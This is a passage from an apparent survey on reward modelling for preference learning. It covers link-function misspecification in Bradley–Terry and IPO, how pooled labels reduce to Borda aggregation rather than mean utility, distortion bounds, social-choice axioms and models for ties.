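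IPO has two further limits when used to train a policy. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that its target is relative to the starting model. With τ at 0.25, the target for h is 2, so if π₀ favours the rejected response by 20 to 1, a perfect fit still leaves the policy favouring it by about 2.7 to 1. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that the loss constrains only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so both responses could become ten times less likely without changing the loss.

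The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) calls IPO "preference model free" because its derivation doesn't use Bradley–Terry. But IPO's squared loss still makes the gap between two responses a linear function of the share of votes.

### The logistic and the normal link

Thurstone's model uses the normal curve as its link function, so the probability of preferring A is Φ(r(A) − r(B)), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The unit of reward differs between the two models, but multiplying the reward gaps in Thurstone's model by 1.6 makes the two curves equally steep at a probability of 0.5. Setting τ to 0.25 does the same for the squared loss.

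| Share preferring A | Logistic gap | Normal gap, rescaled | Squared-loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.05 | 1.60 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.71 | 1.96 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 4.93 | 2.00 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | 2.00 |

The logistic and normal links give nearly the same probabilities up to 90%, so a developer would need many labels on lopsided pairs to tell them apart. But if the model scores the rejected response 10 higher than the chosen one in these units, the factor in front of the gradient is 1.0 for the logistic link and 4.0 for the normal one. A single mistaken label can therefore pull a Thurstone model, which uses the normal link, much harder than a logistic one. Heavy-tailed links, which a later section covers, reduce the pull below that of the logistic link.

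Suppose the probability of choosing a response increases with its reward advantage, but along a different curve from the one in the loss. With only two responses, the fitted gap has the right sign but the wrong size. With more, the fitted gaps must also add up, so that the gap between A and C equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. The log-odds from a normal link don't add up this way, so the best fit is a compromise that matches each response's total wins. This compromise still ranks the responses correctly if every pair is equally common, but it may not otherwise.

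For example, suppose people's choices follow the normal link, with true rewards of 3 for A, 2.7 for B, 1.5 for C and 0 for D. The developer collects comparisons only of A with C, C with D, and B with D. A beats C 93.3% of the time, C beats D equally often, and B beats D 99.7% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these comparisons puts A above D by 2.637 + 2.637 = 5.27 and B above D by 5.66. It therefore wrongly ranks B above A, and more labels on the same pairs would not correct this.

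### Near-certain preferences make other predictions unstable

A reward model infers the reward gap between two responses that nobody compared from their gaps to a third. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows that this inference becomes unstable when people nearly all agree. Suppose 99% prefer A to C and 2% prefer C to B. The log-odds are 4.6 and −3.9, so the A–B gap is their sum, 0.7, and the model predicts that 67% prefer A to B. If training instead puts the first share at 98%, the prediction falls to 50%, and if it puts it at 99.99%, the prediction rises to 99.5% (the paper prints 96%, but its formula gives 99.5%).

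The proof covers any smooth, symmetric, strictly increasing link whose probabilities approach 0 and 1, so the normal link has the same problem. The squared loss uses a linear link, which avoids the problem and would predict 51% in the first case and 52% in the second.

Xu and Kankanhalli looked for the effect in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model, by training it with DPO on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of their comparisons. They varied how often the second beat the third and never compared the first with the third. Small changes in the data moved the trained model from almost never preferring the first animal to the third to almost always preferring it. Some of these jumps did not occur where the formula predicts, so the experiment supports the general warning better than the exact formula. Xu and Kankanhalli attribute the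 mismatches to the model's existing biases and to difficulties in optimisation.

Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that developers accept this instability in narrow safety filters but weaken near-certain preferences when training general-purpose models. They also prove that models for rankings of three or more responses are less sensitive, though such rankings cost more to collect.

### When the right order is enough

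Sun and colleagues first justify Bradley–Terry reward models and then argue that developers can do without them. Their convergence theorem covers a network that computes rewards from embeddings, fixed lists of numbers summarising each prompt and response. It assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the true reward varies smoothly with the embedding, that few pairs have near-unanimous preferences, and that training gets close to the lowest possible loss. Under these conditions, the fitted choice probabilities converge to the true ones, and the rewards converge up to a constant.

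The error bound shrinks very slowly as the number of comparisons, n, grows. Ignoring logarithms and constants, it scales as n^(−s/(s+d)), where d is the length of the embedding and s measures smoothness. If d is 1,000 and s is 4, halving this term takes about 2^251 times as many comparisons. The theorem shows that the method works with unlimited data, but it can't explain why reward models work with tens of thousands of labels. Because small errors in near-certain probabilities become large errors in the reward gap, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses with similar rewards.

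Sun and colleagues argue that Bradley–Terry is unnecessary, starting from the fact that best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the rewards. Their proposed goal is order consistency, which means that the model ranks responses as the true reward does. Because labels are noisy, the developer can only measure agreement with the labellers. Sun and colleagues assume that labellers make more mistakes when the true rewards are close, and prove that high enough agreement with the labels implies a mostly correct order. But for one choice of the constants, even matching 99.96% of the labels guarantees the right order on at most 90% of pairs. No model can match that many labels when people often split 73 to 27, so the support for order consistency comes mainly from the experiments.

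They suggest replacing Bradley–Terry with an ordinary classifier. The developer marks every winner 1 and every loser 0, ignores which responses were compared with each other, and trains a classifier to predict the mark from the response. The classifier's log-odds serve as the reward. With unlimited data, this reward is the log-odds that the response beats one drawn from the comparison distribution. In the earlier example, where 70% of people rank three responses A, B, C and 30% rank them in reverse, the win rates are 70%, 50% and 30%. The reward gap between A and C is 1.69 with the classifier and 1.15 with Bradley–Terry. Both methods rank the responses in the same order here, but the classifier can't correct for the quality of the responses each one was compared with, so a good response that labellers compared only with excellent ones gets a low reward.

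Sun and colleagues compared the methods in more than 12,000 runs, using responses from six language models to prompts from two public datasets. They used an existing reward model in place of labellers, with between 5% and 38% of its labels wrong. They scored each trained reward model by the quality of the response it picked out of 500. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as the share of wrong labels increased, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

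The simulated labellers' choices followed the logistic curve, so Bradley–Terry was correctly specified throughout. Its weaker results must come from learning on limited, noisy data, and the experiments don't show how either method performs when choices follow a different curve. Picking the best of 500 responses also tests only whether the rewards rank responses in the right order.

The same study found that comparing responses to different prompts produced better reward models, especially when responses to the same prompt were similar to each other. Such comparisons would also fix the constant for each prompt that same-prompt comparisons leave undetermined. However, while a simulated labeller can compare a poem with a tax explanation by subtracting their scores, people may find the comparison meaningless.

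Training with a KL penalty, by contrast, depends on the relative sizes of the gaps. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) shows that the same is true when developers instead set a fixed limit on the divergence.

The size of reward differences also matters when outcomes vary. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) gives an example in which one policy always earns a reward of 1. A second policy takes a safe option worth 2 in 10% of cases and gambles in the rest, and each gamble has a 20% chance of earning 5 and otherwise earns 0. The second policy has a higher average reward, 1.1, but wins only 28% of comparisons if labellers always pick the outcome with the higher reward. A developer who counts wins would therefore choose the policy with the lower average reward.

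### Learning without a known link

A developer who needs the sizes of reward gaps but distrusts the logistic curve can try to learn the curve from the labels. Kallus adapts the single-index model from econometrics, in which the two responses affect the choice only through one number, here the reward gap. The probability of choosing A is F(gap), where F is an unknown increasing curve.

The gaps can be inferred from the labels without knowing the curve, because gaps add. If 73% prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the A–C gap must be twice the A–B gap. The share preferring A to C then shows how doubling the gap changes the preference rate. It would be 88% under the logistic link, 89% under the normal link and 96% under a straight line. Kallus proves that if the comparisons cover enough such triples, with a wide enough range of gaps, only the overall scale remains undetermined. The logistic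 and normal links differ by only one percentage point here, which suggests that it can take many labels to tell two plausible curves apart.

The paper develops three training methods. The first alternates between fitting an increasing step curve to the labels and updating the policy. The second estimates the curve by averaging the labels of pairs with similar gaps. The third compares pairs with other pairs instead of estimating the curve. In practice, it applies the logistic loss to the sum of two pairs' gaps.

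Kallus tested these methods with simulated labellers whose link ranged from logistic to one where a reward gap of 1 gives a 56% majority and a gap of 2 gives 94%. In a small artificial problem with 1,000 comparisons, all the methods did well when the link was logistic. The average reward from DPO fell as the link moved away from logistic, while the averaging method did best throughout. A test on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, showed a similar pattern, but it was repeated only four times and took its labels from a reward model. Neither test measures how far real labellers depart from the logistic curve.

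These methods replace the assumption of a known curve with other assumptions. All prompts and labellers must share a single curve, so the methods don't allow for labellers who are more careful about code than about poems. The policy class must contain the best policy, and the comparisons must cover the responses that the starting model tends to write. Letting the curve take any shape can also hide disagreement. In the 70–30 example, all three majorities are 70%, so a curve that jumps to 70% at any positive reward gap and stays flat fits perfectly. Under that curve, the labels contain no information about the sizes of the gaps. The paper's convergence rates require a curve that keeps rising, so they don't apply in this case.

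Zhang and Ying's algorithm uses even less information and has no reward model. It changes the policy's parameters in a random direction, asks labellers to compare results from the old and new versions, and takes a majority vote. If the new version wins, it moves the parameters in that direction; otherwise it moves them in the opposite direction. The link must be smooth, symmetric and strictly increasing, with a positive slope at zero, and labellers must respond to the average reward of the results they see. The gambling example shows why a vote on single results can choose the wrong direction, and Zhang and Ying prove that larger batches reduce this problem.

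They tested the sign method on simulated robots against a version that converts vote shares into reward differences with an assumed logistic link. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, when the labels were logistic, the version with the assumed link scored 1,734 and the sign method 1,589. When the labels followed a straight line, the scores were 1,346 and 1,542. Results on a second robot, Hopper, had the same pattern with smaller differences. These policies had about 6,000 parameters, and the error bound grows with the square root of that number, so the results are weak evidence about language models with billions. The method also needs new labels at every step, so it can't train on comparisons people have already made.

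## Deciding how one reward should combine people who disagree

A reward model gives each response one number, but people may disagree about a response for reasons the model has no access to. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the labeller is, which instructions she followed, or what mood she was in.

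They describe a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions and learns from its customers' comparisons. Most customers come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This benefits the majority slightly but deprives poorer students of information they need to afford college.

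### Why a group of Bradley–Terry labellers doesn't follow Bradley–Terry

Suppose half the labellers care only about accuracy and half only about tone, and each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Response A is accurate and polite, B is polite but wrong, and C is wrong and rude. For the labellers who care about accuracy, A's reward is 3 higher than B's or C's. For those who care about tone, A and B each have a reward 3 higher than C's.

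When people choose between A and B, 95% of the first half and 50% of the second half choose A, or 73% overall. The same share choose B over C. Everyone has a gap of 3 between A and C, so 95% choose A over C. A single Bradley–Terry model that matched the two 73% shares would predict 88% for A over C, so it can't fit all three comparisons.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a general proof that some mixtures of Bradley–Terry labellers cannot be represented by a single Bradley–Terry model. It also cites Dumoulin and colleagues (2023), who treated preference learning as estimating a probability distribution and used this view to show why labellers with diverse opinions are hard to learn from.

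The mismatch arises because the data average people's choice probabilities rather than their reward gaps. The logistic curve flattens at both ends, so a very strong preference moves the average probability only slightly more than a fairly strong one.

For example, suppose 80% of labellers favour A by 1 unit and 20% favour B by 10. The mean reward favours B by 1.2 (0.2·10 − 0.8·1). If everyone chooses the response they favour, A wins 80% of the time and Bradley–Terry gives it a lead of log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If each person instead chooses with Bradley–Terry noise, A wins 58% of the time and leads by 0.34. Raising the minority's preference from 10 to 100 would increase B's lead in mean reward from 1.2 to 19.2, but both of A's Bradley–Terry leads would stay the same to two decimal places.

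### The fitted order is the Borda order

Suppose the developer has more than two responses to compare, draws both responses in each pair independently from the same distribution, lets every response have its own reward, and collects unlimited labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry then ranks responses by their Borda score, the average probability of beating a response drawn from that distribution.

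The proof starts from the balance between predicted and observed wins. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this condition back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and give a short version of the argument. At the best fit, every response y satisfies

Borda(y) = average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over responses z from the comparison distribution.

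The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. When all pairs are equally common, adding a squared penalty on the rewards doesn't change the order, because it only adds another increasing term.

Independent sampling gives every response the same mix of opponents. Without it, the fitted order can differ from the order of raw win rates.

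Cleaning the labels can also change how the reward combines people's preferences. Some developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues note that the reward then ranks responses by how many others each one beats by majority vote, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule.

The two rules can select different winners. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Ninety percent value B at 3, including everyone who likes A, and the rest value it at 1. Everyone values C at 2. A beats both opponents with 60% of the vote, and B beats C with 90%. A wins under the Copeland rule and also has the highest mean reward, at 6, compared with 2.8 for B and 2 for C. But B has the highest Borda score because it beats C so widely, and the fitted Bradley–Terry reward is about 0.15 higher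 for B than for A.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a condition under which the Borda count ranks responses in the same order as their mean utility. A response's deviation is the difference between a random person's utility for it and its average utility across people. These deviations must be independent and identically distributed across responses, and the difference between any two of them must have a positive probability of falling arbitrarily close to zero. Then, of two responses, the one with the higher mean beats the other more than half the time, and it beats any third response at least as often as the other does.

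This condition rules out a response that divides people more than others do. In the 80–20 example, the typical person favours A but the average gap favours B. That can't happen when the deviations are independent and identically distributed, because the difference between any two is then symmetric. The condition guarantees only the order of the rewards, not the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

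### How the Borda score compresses strong preferences

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove an identity that explains the difference from the mean. Suppose each person always chooses the response she values more, and all responses are equally common. Then

Borda(y) = average over people of F(u(y)),

where u(y) is a person's utility for y and F(u(y)) is the share of responses she values less, with ties counting half. In other words, the Borda score converts each person's utilities to percentiles and averages those. The mean reward averages the utilities themselves.

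If a person's utilities follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a utility of 0 is at the 50th percentile and 2 is at the 98th. Raising a response's utility from 0 to 2 therefore adds 48 points to her contribution, and raising it from 2 to 10 adds about 2 more. Percentiles also remove differences in scale between people, so someone who cares intensely about every response has the same influence as someone who hardly cares but ranks them in the same order.

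Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for the effects of hidden context in HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which some labellers chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models on each kind of label separately and on both together, then tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot produce harmful text.

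The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both. The harmlessness model was no better than chance at identifying the more helpful response to ordinary prompts.

In the original data, a model could often guess from the prompt which instructions the labellers had followed, so the team had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite criterion. The experiment shows what happens when the criterion is hidden, but it probably overstates the problem in the original dataset. A developer who records which instructions each labeller followed can train separate models and decide openly how to combine them. The team proposes predicting a range of rewards for each response when the context was not recorded, which a later section covers.

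### Anonymous comparisons cannot identify the mean reward

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no loss can, in general, recover the mean of people's values from the same labels. Their proof uses two populations in which everyone values A at 0. In the first, half the people value B at 3 and half at −1, so its mean is 1. In the second, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so its mean is −1. If people choose the option they value more, B wins exactly half the time in both populations. An algorithm given only the choices must therefore give the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for at least one.

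Noisy choices would distinguish these two populations, since B would win 61% of the time in the first and 39% in the second. But they can't distinguish some others. Suppose 20% of people favour A by 10, the remaining 80% favour B by 0.51, and everyone follows Bradley–Terry. The vote is 50–50, while the mean favours A by 1.6. If A and B swap roles, the vote is still 50–50, but the mean now favours B by 1.6.

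Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any continuous link function. Starting from any population, they multiply everyone's rewards by a large number and add enough indifferent people to restore the original mean. As the multiplier grows, the votes on every pair approach 50–50, regardless of how the options rank by mean reward, so no fixed number of labels is enough to recover that ranking reliably.

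Halpern and colleagues note one exception. If each person's probability of choosing A rises linearly with her own reward gap, the average probability gives the average gap. This condition depends on how people choose, so a developer can't make it true by choosing a different loss.

### The order depends on which responses labellers compare

The mean reward of a response doesn't depend on its rivals, but its Borda score does. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with two equally large groups whose choices follow Bradley–Terry:

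| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Y | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose X and Y are equally common in the comparisons. Y has the higher Borda score if Z makes up 2% of the responses that labellers see, but X has the higher score if Z makes up 4%. The switch happens near 3.7%, where X and Y are almost tied, so this change would hardly affect a policy trained with a KL penalty. But X's lead keeps growing as Z becomes more common. With all three equally common, X has a Borda score of 0.524 and Y has 0.507, although Y still has the higher mean.

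Language models can cause such shifts by accident, because they often write the same answer in slightly different words. Adding a near-copy of Z has the same effect on X and Y as showing Z more often. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues, which gives less weight to responses that have many close neighbours. The reward then depends on how the developer chooses to measure closeness.

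The Borda score can also favour a response that nobody likes much. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of people value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third assigns the reverse values. The last third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The medium summary has the highest Borda score, even though its mean value is 1 and the long and short summaries each have a mean of 1.33.

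With Bradley–Terry noise, it beats each rival only 50.3% of the time. If people always choose what they favour, it beats each rival two thirds of the time, and its fitted reward is 0.69 higher than theirs. Making labellers more consistent therefore increases the distortion in this example.

Shirali and colleagues looked for both effects in Pew Research Center surveys. In response to one question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers grouped them as Republicans, Democrats and others, and inferred each group's rewards from how often its members chose each of four answers. The second-least enthusiastic answer had the highest Borda score, although each group ranked it only second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest mean reward. Moving 20% of the comparison distribution from some answers to others changed the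 Borda winner.

Changing the comparison distribution could alter the Borda order in 306 of the 1,519 questions and the winner in 136. In half of the cases where the order could change, moving less than 23% of the distribution was enough. These figures show that the sensitivity isn't limited to invented examples, but the rewards behind them are uncertain because the calculation assumes that everyone in a political group has the same rewards and that differences within the group are noise. Shirali and colleagues chose the vehicle question to illustrate the problem, and report that the Borda and mean orders agreed for most questions.

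### What labels from identified people can repair

Knowing which labels came from the same person helps distinguish disagreement from indifference. Suppose responses A and B each get half the votes. If everyone is indifferent, a person asked twice will give the same answer half the time, but if people are split into two firmly opposed camps, she will give the same answer almost every time.

Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same person to estimate V, the variance of the reward gap between people. With m for the mean gap, they approximate the share choosing A as

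σ(m) + ½·σ″(m)·V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic curve. DPO uses only the first term. In a small artificial problem, adding the second term brought the trained policy closer to the best one.

The approximation works only when disagreement is moderate. In the 80–20 example, m is −1.2 and V is 19.4, so the formula predicts that 116% of people choose A. Estimating V also requires a person's two answers to be independent given her rewards. A labeller who remembers her first answer and repeats it would appear to have a strong preference.

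Shirali and colleagues can recover the mean exactly if every group labels every pair once, the groups are equally large, and each group follows Bradley–Terry. Their loss uses only the pairs on which all groups agree. Among those pairs, the log-odds that everyone chose A rather than B equal the sum of the groups' gaps, which is the number of groups times the mean gap. For two groups with gaps of 3 and −1, the log-odds are 2, so the mean is 1.

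They tested this loss on HH-RLHF with three simulated groups that preferred long, short and medium-length text. The reward model ranked 93.9% of test pairs in the same order as the mean reward, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training on anonymous labels. The team kept drawing labels for each pair until all three groups agreed, which would be expensive with real people. If five groups represented the population in the 80–20 example, all five would agree only about once in 190 attempts.

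With more than three groups, any loss that recovers the mean and depends on the responses only through the policy's probabilities can't use any pair on which groups disagree. Shirali and colleagues therefore suggest fitting a separate reward model to each group and averaging the results. This uses all the labels, but the developer must know the groups and have enough data for each.

### How much average utility a method can lose

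Even if a method can't learn people's mean utility, it might still select responses whose mean utility is close to the highest available. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the shortfall by distortion, which is the highest mean utility available divided by the mean utility the method achieves, in the worst case over populations. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a person chooses A over B with probability σ(k·(u(A) − u(B))). A larger k means more consistent choices.

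With one comparison per person and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k)).

The distortion of the Borda rule is at most the square of this number.

| k | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.4 |
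| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.0 | 25 |

The 80–20 example fits this framework with k = 10. Suppose the majority values A at 0.1 and B at 0, and the minority values A at 0 and B at 1. The mean value is 0.08 for A and 0.2 for B, so selecting A gives a distortion of 0.2/0.08 = 2.5.

The lower bound comes from the shape of the logistic curve. It equals the curve's slope at a gap of zero divided by its average slope between zero and the largest possible gap. For a straight line, this ratio would be 1 and nothing would be lost. Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a small minority values one response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the majority slightly prefers the alternatives. The groups are balanced so that every vote splits 50–50, which makes the best response impossible to identify.

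Nash learning from human feedback achieves this lower bound. It uses no reward model and instead looks for a policy whose responses win at least half their comparisons, on average, against those of any other allowed policy. The best policy is one of those others, so the proof can compare the two directly, and the factor from the curve's flattening appears only once. The proof for Borda compares the winner with the average response and the average response with the best one, so the factor appears twice. For large k, Borda's distortion is at least about k, twice the lowest possible.

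The guarantee for Borda also disappears when the policy has to stay close to its starting model. Suppose labellers compare almost everything with C, which the starting model almost never writes. A large majority values A slightly, and a tiny minority values B highly. B can then beat C slightly more often than A does and get the higher reward, although its mean utility is far lower than A's. The policy can't move to C because it must stay close to the starting model, so it favours B over A.

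In such cases, the distortion of RLHF grows exponentially with k. It has no upper limit for a given k if the developer may also choose which responses appear together. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the distortion can be this large when the starting model writes the responses that labellers compare. These results describe worst cases, so they don't predict the distortion on a typical dataset. They are still a reason to check that the compared responses resemble those the policy will write.

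### Axioms that convex losses break

Social choice theory also judges voting rules by axioms, which are conditions that any reasonable rule should satisfy. Ge, Halpern and colleagues consider two in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024). Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers A to B, A gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some available reward function orders every pair as the majority does, the fitted reward function does too.

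If every response has its own reward, the Borda theorem implies that Bradley–Terry satisfies the first axiom when labellers compare all pairs equally often. It fails the second, as the example with values of 10, 3 and 2 shows. Ge and colleagues prove that when rewards are instead a weighted sum of fixed features, both axioms can fail for any loss that is either strictly convex, or convex and never falling as the error grows, provided that some reward gap has a lower loss than a gap of zero. The Bradley–Terry loss meets these conditions.

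A small example, adapted from their construction, shows how a combined reward can go against everyone's preferences. Each response has two features, x and y. In this example, 70% of people value x + y, and the other 30% value −x.

| Response | Features (x, y) | Majority's value | Minority's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 |
| B | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (−0.002, 0.003) | 0.001 | 0.002 |

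Everyone prefers D to C. If labellers compare all pairs equally often and choose what they favour, the best Bradley–Terry weights are about 0.43 for x and 0.21 for y. This gives D a reward of about −0.0002, below C's reward of 0. The disputed comparisons determine the weights almost entirely, because their options differ much more in features than C and D do. The mistake is harmless here because C and D are almost the same, but it shows that even unanimous labels don't guarantee the right order.

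Ge and colleagues first try a loss that uses only the majority's choice on each pair. This restores majority consistency, but they prove that no rule for linear rewards that uses only majority choices can satisfy Pareto optimality. They then construct a rule that satisfies both axioms by searching over possible rankings, but a developer couldn't use it as a loss in ordinary training.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, asked whether a more flexible reward would solve the problem. They treated principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters, since a few principles will agree more often than a large group of people will. They showed that Pareto optimality can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a network with suitably bounded parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two.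 Their examples use more responses as the reward becomes more flexible, so the result doesn't mean that a large network must fail on a given small dataset.

They then changed the data instead of the loss. For linear rewards, they recover Pareto optimality under suitable assumptions if the differences between compared responses are spread evenly across all directions and have equal length. Majority consistency can still fail. Real comparisons are unlikely to be this regular, but the result suggests that developers could reduce failures of Pareto optimality by selecting or reweighting pairs while keeping the usual loss.

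### Choosing between the Borda score and the mean

The mean takes account of how much people have at stake. It lets the students who need the Pell Grant outweigh a majority that finds the information slightly annoying, and it doesn't change when labellers see different alternatives. Shirali and colleagues also argue formally that, because adding a constant to all of one person's rewards doesn't change their comparisons, a sensible way of combining rewards shouldn't depend on such constants. Under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards meet this requirement. Maximising the reward of the worst-off person, for example, doesn't meet it, because adding a constant to one person's rewards can change who is worst off.

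The Borda score has the advantage of limiting each person's influence. If 999 people favour A by 1 and one person favours B by 2,000, B has the higher mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. With Borda, that one person counts no more than anyone else who ranks the responses the same way.

A person can still gain by lying about her preferences, for instance by ranking her favourite's strongest rival last. Borda also doesn't guarantee a compromise that no group strongly objects to, although Halpern and colleagues describe its winner that way. In the 80–20 example, it selects the response that a fifth of people strongly oppose.

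The mean also requires utilities that are comparable between people, which separate reward models don't provide. Bradley–Terry measures each group's rewards relative to the noise in that group's answers. If two groups care equally but one group's answers are half as noisy, a simple average gives that group twice the influence.

A developer could rescale each group's rewards to the same range, but that is also a decision about how much each group's preferences count. In the 80–20 example, rescaling would give everyone a gap of 1, and the mean would then favour A by 0.6 instead of B by 1.2.

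## Collecting and fitting ties

The Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for "equally good", even when two responses have the same reward. Developers can keep ties out of the data by making annotators pick a winner. If they allow ties, they can discard them, choose a random winner for each, or use a loss that gives ties their own probability.

### How current datasets treat ties

People often use a tie option when they have one. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that draws made up roughly 30–40% of three public datasets from Arena. HelpSteer2-Preference made labellers pick a winner unless both responses were so bad that picking one was pointless. In that case, labellers could answer "neither response is valid", and Wang and colleagues excluded those answers. Their guidelines for the later HelpSteer3-Preference limit this answer to pairs in which both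 responses deserve an overall rating of 1 or 2.

Combining several people's answers can produce something like a tie even when the scale doesn't offer one. The HelpSteer2-Preference scale runs from −3 to 3 without a zero, but answers of −1, −1 and 1 have an average that rounds to zero. In the clean-up described earlier, the team dropped the 10% of pairs whose three closest answers were more than two points apart and the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

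None of the people comparing these responses rated them as equal. A pair with exactly three answers passes both rules only if all three people chose the same response. If they disagreed, their answers can be within two points of each other only if they are a mix of −1s and 1s, and the average of three such answers rounds to zero. Suppose each person independently prefers A with probability 60%. Among the pairs that are kept, A wins 0.216/(0.216 + 0.064), or 77%. The log-odds exactly triple, from 0.41 to 1.22, although people's preferences haven't changed.

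This kind of filtering is common. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that the developers of Llama 3 dropped pairs of similar responses before DPO. Other datasets record ties as wins. In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that a widely used training set marks one of two answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois as preferred, although GPT-4 had given both a score of 8.5.

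### Two models of a tie

Rao and Kupper proposed a model in 1967 in which a labeller reports a tie when the difference she perceives is too small. Her perceived difference is the reward gap plus logistic noise. She picks A if it is above a threshold α, B if it is below −α, and otherwise calls a tie. With ν = e^α, this gives

P(A wins) = e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + ν·e^(r(B))) = σ(gap − log ν)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) · P(A wins) · P(B wins).

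At ν = 1 there are no ties and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. With a larger ν, people need a bigger difference between two responses before they choose one. Two equal responses tie with probability (ν − 1)/(ν + 1), which is 50% when ν is 3. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) uses this model to turn tournaments between a language model's own arguments into training rewards. It adds a penalty to keep the scores of undefeated arguments finite.

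Davidson started in 1970 from a different requirement. He wanted the ratio of A's wins to B's wins to equal e^gap, as in Bradley–Terry, and the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. Writing κ for his tie parameter, the three outcomes have these weights:

A wins: e^(gap/2); B wins: e^(−gap/2); tie: 2κ.

Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives the probabilities. There are no ties when κ = 0, and equal responses tie with probability κ/(1 + κ).

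With either model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed answer. Training on a win for A raises the reward gap, while training on a tie moves it towards zero. The developer can learn the tie parameter from the data or fix it. Chen and colleagues set ν to 3 and κ to 1, so that responses with equal rewards tie half the time.

### What happens when training ignores the ties

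If labellers follow the Rao–Kupper model with ν = 3 and the true gap between A and B is 1, A wins e/(e + 3) = 47.5% of the time, B wins 10.9%, and 41.5% of the answers are ties. If the developer splits the ties at random, A's share becomes 47.5 + 20.8 = 68.3%, and the fitted Bradley–Terry gap is 0.77. If the developer discards them, A wins 47.5/58.5 ≈ 81% of the remaining comparisons, and the fitted gap is 1.47. The table gives the gaps that best fit each pair on its own.

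| True gap | Rao–Kupper, ties split | Rao–Kupper, ties discarded | Davidson (κ = 1), ties split | Davidson, ties discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 1.47 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.61 | 2.80 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.54 | 3.98 | 1.50 | 3.00 |

Under Davidson's model, discarding ties does no harm beyond the loss of data. The tie's weight, 2κ, drops out, leaving odds of e^(gap/2)/e^(−gap/2) = e^gap, so the decisive answers follow Bradley–Terry exactly. Splitting the ties when κ is 1 halves every gap, which the developer can offset by halving β in the KL penalty. Under Rao–Kupper, neither treatment rescales every gap by the same factor. A gap of 3 should be three times as large as a gap of 1, but it is 3.3 times as large after splitting and 2.7 times as large after discarding.

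The harm from discarding ties therefore depends on how people decide to call a tie. Discarding them does no harm if people first decide whether they see any difference and then, if they do, choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) uses a model of this kind for language models that compare texts. One equation gives the probability that the language model mentions a feature, and another gives the probability that it favors one text on that feature.

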